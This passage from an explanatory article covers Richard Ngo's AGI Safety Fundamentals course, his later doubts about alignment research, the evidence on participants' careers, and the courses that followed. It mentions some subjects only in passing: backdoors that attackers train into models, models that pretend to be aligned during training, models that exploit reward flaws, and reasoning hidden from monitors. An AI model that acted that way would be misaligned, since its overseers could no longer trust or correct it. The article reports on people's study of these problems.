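People often defended this kind of work with the "overhang" argument that using up easy improvements now will make later progress slower and less sudden. Ngo objected that safety researchers had found reasons to speed up almost every input to AI, including algorithms, investment and public understanding, until hardly anything was left to slow progress down later. He concluded that people who tend to achieve the opposite of their stated goals should not be trusted with great power, and neither should communities that fail to hold them accountable. He did not claim to know that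 faster progress had been bad for the world.

Ngo now thinks the label "alignment research" is too corrupted to show that work is good for the world, although he still considers the alignment problem real and extremely important. He has also become warier of scalable oversight. He thinks research on judging tasks that nobody can currently check may be the next big source of capabilities, and he expects most of it to help train today's models but not to help oversee much more capable ones.

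### Choosing an employer by its honesty

Ngo wants people to demand honest public conversations about what happened, and to consider how sincerely others take part when deciding whom to work for, fund or associate with. He also suggests that they make decisions as if they were also deciding for many others. Someone who did this would be less likely to join an unethical organisation in the hope of limiting its harm. He asks people to state publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, and to acknowledge when those beliefs turn out to be wrong.

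Ngo applies some of this to himself, writing that prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He was also horrified to find that he had once strongly downvoted a post about the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies. He takes little credit for leaving OpenAI, since the main trigger was the company dissolving the team he worked with.

*Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to the series, quotes his list of mistakes the community is still making. They include trusting Anthropic too much and building automated alignment researchers, which he considers very similar to capabilities work.

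Marks raised the most important objection, that everything depends on whether this research made things worse. Many of the visible faults of AI products are alignment faults, so almost any progress on alignment will also make the products more valuable. Today's models could also be worse than they are, for instance by reasoning without leaving any text that people can monitor. Marks wanted a careful comparison of the benefits with the harm. Ngo replied that nobody could reliably work out what would have happened otherwise, and that he was more concerned with how much people had rationalised. That uncertainty is a fair reason to distrust confident defences of past work, but it makes his own claim that the field went wrong just as hard to check.

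Ngo did change his mind on one point after a participant noted that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, had praised an early paper on training with human feedback. Ngo said this moved him somewhat towards thinking the research had been a reasonable bet that only looked bad in hindsight. Another participant then pointed out that Yudkowsky had mainly liked how the researchers measured when the method broke down.

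Kulveit thought Ngo's standards would be hard to live by. In early 2023 his group discussed several ways to make language models more capable but published none of them, and people get no credit for work they choose not to do. Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Ngo praised for his integrity, got much of his audience by joining OpenAI and then leaving. Someone who had refused to join might have gone unnoticed. Ngo accepted that the money and prestige he had gained from OpenAI should make people more sceptical of his advice. He said he was trying to reach a small group who could meet the standard, and he expected communities that give credit for restraint to achieve more in the long run.

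Halberstadt (2026) argued in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* that refusing a safety job at a leading company achieves nothing, because someone equally skilled who does not care about the risk will take it. This may be true of a single vacancy, but it is weaker as a rule for a whole community, since Ngo's complaint is that the "someone else" in such arguments was often another alignment researcher reasoning the same way. Halberstadt still recommended that people publicly set their red lines before they start, which is close to what Ngo asks.

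### His turn to agent foundations

Ngo now works on agent foundations and calls it the only part of alignment research that consistently aims at deep scientific understanding. He was fairly dismissive of it for his first five years in the field and took it up only around 2024. He hopes it will help align AGI built from neural networks and compares it with the theories of Newton and Darwin, which explained far more than anyone had expected.

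Ngo's emphasis has changed considerably since 2023, when he thought nearly all the best alignment research worked closely with neural networks. He now praises early rationalist writers for developing simple ideas that other communities could not think about clearly, and accepts that important concepts can come from philosophy as well as experiments. Agent foundations still meets his old requirement for conceptual research because it produces theorems.

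One early contributor to the subject called it an extremely enjoyable field of mathematics and philosophy but saw little connection with the AI systems companies are now building. Another reader doubted that something as complicated as intelligence could have a theory like those in physics. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton, but he acknowledged that some fields have resisted such theories, and nobody can yet tell whether intelligence will too. He also admitted that he had not fully explained why a deep theory of agents would help alignment more than capabilities.

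In October 2025, Ngo published a politics curriculum with Samo Burja, a writer on how institutions rise and decline. He wrote in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that he expects the same principles to govern agents of every size, and therefore that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve alignment research. The two opening posts of his 2026 series do not discuss AGI Safety Fundamentals or his 2023 career advice, and so leave open whether his criticism extends to either. In his exchange with Marks, he promised a new curriculum that would approach alignment through the philosophy of science.

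## What is known about the course's effect on the field

Nobody has published a comparison between people who took AGI Safety Fundamentals and similar people who did not. The evidence about careers comes mostly from the organisers, who surveyed the summer 2021 participants and later looked up what the 2022 participants were doing. The course's influence on other courses is easier to trace.

### What the 2021 participants reported

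Of the 168 people who got places in the summer 2021 round, around 120 attended at least three quarters of the discussions, and 83 filled in a feedback form afterwards.

The form asked participants how likely they were to pursue a career in AI safety, and how likely they had been before the course. The average answer rose from 57.5% before the course to 68% after it. 42% said they were now more concerned about the risks of AI, 49% had not changed their view, 5% were less concerned and 4% were unsure. Some who had become more concerned said they saw few concrete paths to safety and had realised how few people were working on the problem. Those who had become less concerned generally felt they understood the subject better, but had also noticed how much researchers disagreed.

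The organisers asked about interest "before" and "after" the course in the same form, because they thought people might exaggerate their interest when applying. But participants had to remember how they had felt months earlier, and those who liked the course may have remembered being less interested than they were. Asking the "before" question once people had a place but before the first meeting would have reduced both problems.

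The missing answers are a bigger weakness. If the 85 people who did not reply were no more likely to pursue a safety career than before, the average rise among all 168 was only about five points, and it was smaller if some of them had lost interest. One person who did reply had considered AI safety for five years and decided during the course that it was the wrong career. All applicants were also already curious about the subject, so some would have become more committed over those months without the course.

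Participants differed a lot in what they thought they would have done without the course. One thought they would have read most of the texts eventually, but months or years later. Another thought they probably wouldn't have taken AI safety seriously at all. The organisers chose such comments to show a range of views, so we can't tell from them how common each view was.

Fifteen of the 28 facilitators also gave feedback. On average, they thought 1.5 people in their cohort of about five were at least 80% likely to pursue a career in AI safety.

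### What the 2022 participants did next

In 2024, BlueDot Impact published better evidence, which counted what people were doing instead of what they intended to do. It covered the 2022 round, which used Ngo's curriculum. Of the 450 applicants, 342 received offers. Staff judged from the application forms that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. They later searched for all 342 on LinkedIn, personal websites and blogs, and sent them a survey in January 2024. They concluded that 123 (36%) were now working on AI safety more or less full-time.

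Of the 105 additional people, 85 already wanted to work on AI safety when they applied and had tentative plans for doing so. BlueDot claims only that the course helped this group find good roles sooner and do better work in them. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan. BlueDot compared their original plans with their later actions and survey answers, and decided that most of them would not have been in the field without the course, although the conclusion of its analysis counts all 20. By BlueDot's estimate, the course brought at most about 6% of participants into the field and sped up the progress of a larger number.

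That could still be good value. BlueDot put the cost at roughly £440 per student, or about £150,000 for 342 people, which comes to £7,500 for each of the 20. Even if only five of them owed their careers to the course, the cost would be about £30,000 each.

The estimate depends heavily on the organisers' judgement of what counts as safety work and what people would have done otherwise. ChatGPT also came out between the two counts, and interest in AI safety grew quickly, which may have made the field easier to enter with or without the course. BlueDot could not check whether people who finished did better than people who dropped out early, because in 2022 it mostly did not know who attended the meetings or did the readings.

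BlueDot could have done the same lookup for the 108 applicants who did not receive offers. They were probably less qualified on average, so the comparison would have favoured the course. But if, say, a quarter of them had also ended up in AI safety, the 36% would look much less impressive.

### How to find out whether such courses work

In late 2026, BlueDot Impact's website made its latest claim, that a quarter of graduates move into "impactful roles" within six months of finishing a course. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) criticised this figure because BlueDot did not say which roles counted, how many graduates it had included or how it had learned about their roles. The figure is therefore harder to assess than the older analysis of the 2022 round, which covered all three points at least roughly.

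Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, checked what 17 training programmes, including BlueDot and MATS, had published. None reported a comparison group, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results. Bernardi had written in 2024 that organisers could never know which steps people took because of a course, since those who take it are already interested. Thomas-Walters thought organisers could get a reasonable estimate from applicants who had narrowly missed a place.

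The method works because programmes score their applicants and admit those above some cutoff. Applicants just above and just below it should be very similar, since small differences in score are weak evidence of differences in ability. If those just above are clearly more likely to be working on AI safety eighteen months later, the programme is probably the reason. Researchers could find most outcomes online, without a survey. Many programmes have too few applicants near the cutoff for this, but BlueDot now teaches thousands of people and might have enough.

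Several people in the discussion objected that a few exceptional participants, who are far above the cutoff, may account for most of a programme's impact. Thomas-Walters replied that exceptional people are also the most likely to succeed without help. Ryan Kidd of MATS argued that his programme mainly aims to get talented people into the field faster, which is valuable even if they would have arrived eventually. BlueDot's course could likewise have sped up the 85 people in its analysis who had already planned to work on AI safety. Comparing participants with near-misses could test this too, by measuring how long each group took to find a first job in the field.

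None of this would show whether the field gained anything when a participant was hired, because the employer might otherwise have found someone equally good. Someone would have to ask employers about this, and none of the 17 programmes had published anything on it.

### The courses that followed

In 2022, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a course by the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks. *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* said Ngo's course had "filled a huge hole in AI safety education" and called it the best resource for a conceptual overview. But it argued that newcomers also needed a course on experimental research, with the lectures and assignments of a normal university course. It also called for something for machine-learning researchers who were not already open to the idea that AI might threaten humanity's survival. Hendrycks's course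 had programming assignments on subjects such as detecting unusual inputs and finding hidden behaviour that an attacker has trained into a model, and it left out research that had no experimental side yet. Thomas Woodside, who helped design the course, had written the program that sorted Ngo's summer 2021 participants into cohorts.

Other groups adapted the syllabus more directly. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie taught a version to master's students at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, in ten two-hour sessions. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, says its courses there and in a master's programme in mathematics and machine learning are the first accredited AI safety courses in France. It also started ML4Good, a series of bootcamps that organisers have run about a dozen times around the world.

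Segerie and two colleagues then began turning the French course into a textbook, later named the AI Safety Atlas. In their application for funding on Manifund, a website where donors support projects, they wrote that most AI safety courses worldwide used the AI Safety Fundamentals syllabus as their core. Of the courses they had looked at in Cambridge, Berkeley, Harvard and MIT, many used it or a small variation. They had a reason to emphasise how widely it was used, because that meant a large market for a better textbook, but student groups clearly did copy it.

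The application also criticised Ngo's decision to assign existing texts, which had made the course quick to produce. Each text assumed background knowledge that beginners lacked, so they followed its links to other texts, which had links of their own. Writers used different names for the same idea, such as "reward misspecification" and "specification gaming". Students complained that the readings took much longer than the course estimated. One of the textbook's writers, known as Markov, had taken part in five cohorts, some run independently by universities. He found that half the participants had typically dropped out by the fourth week, and often only two or three out of ten or twelve still came regularly at the end.

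Bernardi gave a completion rate of 75% to 80%, compared with about 20% for large open online courses. The two accounts may describe different cohorts, and the 2021 attendance figures are closer to Bernardi's. Markov's experience still suggests that the syllabus worked less well without the central organisers, who could move people between groups and replace missing facilitators. The textbook writers reported that 90% of participants in ML4Good preferred an early version of their book to BlueDot's materials. They were promoting the book, but beginners would plausibly rather read one continuous explanation than a list of links.

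A student group at MIT still uses the old name. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) outlines an eight-week reading group that begins with optional machine-learning material and the prospects for AGI, then covers outer alignment, inner alignment, ways AI could cause a catastrophe, scalable oversight, interpretability, governance and careers. This is close to Ngo's order, though the group has added newer subjects such as AI control and models that pretend to be aligned during training. The group assigns no reading between meetings.

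### BlueDot's growth and its present course

According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, the organisation had 400 participants in its first AI safety course in 2022, then taught 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. By late 2026 the total had passed 10,000. BlueDot had raised $71 million and given out $12.6 million in grants, partly to help people change careers. It had 20 staff, planned to grow to 50 within a year, and had moved its headquarters to San Francisco.

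Most of those 10,000 people never studied Ngo's syllabus. BlueDot had taught only about 1,300 people by the end of 2023, when it was replacing his syllabus, and some of those people had taken other courses. Still, the figures show that BlueDot, which grew out of the reading group, found far more demand than anyone had expected in 2021.

BlueDot Impact's outline for the alignment course that came after Ngo's kept scalable oversight and interpretability, and added units on AI control and on measuring the risks of releasing a model. It had no unit on agent foundations. One reader who noticed the omission considered starting a separate course on conceptual alignment for people who already knew the basics.

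BlueDot Impact then replaced its alignment course with a wider set of courses. It explained that OpenAI's o3 model had shown that AI progress was speeding up, and that its staff had interviewed more than 50 experts about what was needed. The new courses are based on "defence in depth", the idea of having several layers of protection in case one fails. They range from technical alignment to helping society withstand the effects of AI.

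The nearest current equivalent to Ngo's course is BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, a 30-hour course that people can take over six days or six weeks. Its format is similar, with two to three hours of reading and writing before each online meeting, but groups now have about eight participants and meet for two hours. Unlike Ngo's course, it is meant for people who already know the basics of how language models are trained. BlueDot also strongly recommends that they first take a separate course on where AI is heading.

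Ngo spent three weeks on the case for concern, but BlueDot Impact's new course covers the technical problem in one unit. The reading list in *Unit 1* still includes an article on specification gaming, and now has one on recent models that exploit flaws in their rewards. Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like*, core reading in 2022, is now optional. *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* was optional in Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* and is now core reading. The new course still covers scalable oversight, with a reading in *Unit 2* on whether people can extend their feedback to complex tasks.

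Much of the rest is new. Participants study how to test what a model can do and whether it will do it, then read about the safety tests of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. One unit covers interpretability, as in Ngo's late 2022 version, and another covers how to limit harm, on the assumption that some will get through. There is no unit on agent foundations, which Ngo now works on. The four-week project has become a separate programme, and the course ends with a one-page plan for what to do next.

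These changes fit a course meant to prepare people for jobs, since far more organisations now test and monitor AI systems than in 2022. But someone who takes only this course will learn less about the theoretical questions behind the field. The plan for the French textbook, by contrast, included a full chapter on agent foundations.

### Whether it was a good idea to run the course

In the 2022 figures, about four fifths of the people who entered the field after the course had already wanted to, which partly supports the early critics who thought serious newcomers could teach themselves. Bernardi also conceded that it made little sense to teach large numbers of people when few organisations could help them continue afterwards. But he thought publishing a syllabus helped even capable people, because seeing what already existed made them feel able to criticise it or notice what was missing.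 One 2021 participant thought that without the course they would have spent another year or two reading papers occasionally and choosing them less well. If the course saved many people a year, it was useful even to those who could have managed without it.

The fear that the course would draw people into building AGI is harder to assess. Bernardi thought this fear had been reasonable before ChatGPT, and that the course might lead more people to work on building AGI than on making it safe. BlueDot counted the participants who went into safety work, but published no count of those who went into capabilities research. It names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among its alumni's employers, but doesn't say how many alumni work in each kind of job. Ngo later argued that alignment research itself sped up AI. If he is right, some of the people BlueDot counted as successes may have contributed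 to that too.

A third worry is that a shared syllabus makes people think alike. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that AI safety's funders and researchers are so closely connected that they may mistake groupthink for truth. Its examples include the rush into mechanistic interpretability, where academics complained that newcomers kept reinventing existing methods. The article does not discuss Ngo's course, but a reading list that student groups copied from Cambridge to Berkeley could plausibly add to the problem.

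Bernardi thought that a shared framework builds a field. He believed people make progress when they think about a problem in broadly the same terms, and that a syllabus gives critics something definite to disagree with. The course produced some critics of this kind, such as the participant who questioned its assumptions about an AGI's goals. Another finished the 2021 round convinced that the AGI safety community was too insular and needed to talk to other disciplines.

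BlueDot's success may have narrowed the field in a different way. One person who helped local groups complained that people wanting to start their own courses were often asked why they didn't just send everyone to BlueDot. Kidd, who gave money to the French textbook, did not see why BlueDot and the Center for AI Safety should be the only organisations producing such material.

The risk that the course would narrow newcomers' thinking was probably greatest in 2021 and early 2022, when they had few other structured introductions to the field. Since then, the main courses have come to differ more in subject matter and style. Nobody seems to have tested whether people who took Ngo's course hold more similar views than those who learned on their own.

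### The exercises and the career advice

There is very little evidence that Ngo's 2022 exercises or his career posts had effects of their own. LessWrong featured the exercises and readers discussed both, but this shows only that people noticed them. None of the later courses described here credits the exercises, and BlueDot's analysis of careers did not cover the exercises.

The effect of Ngo's career advice is especially hard to separate from the course's, because his syllabus ended with some of that advice. BlueDot now tells newcomers to start with a problem they want to solve rather than with the available jobs, and to get going. This resembles Ngo's advice not to wait for permission, but such advice is common, and BlueDot does not attribute it to him.
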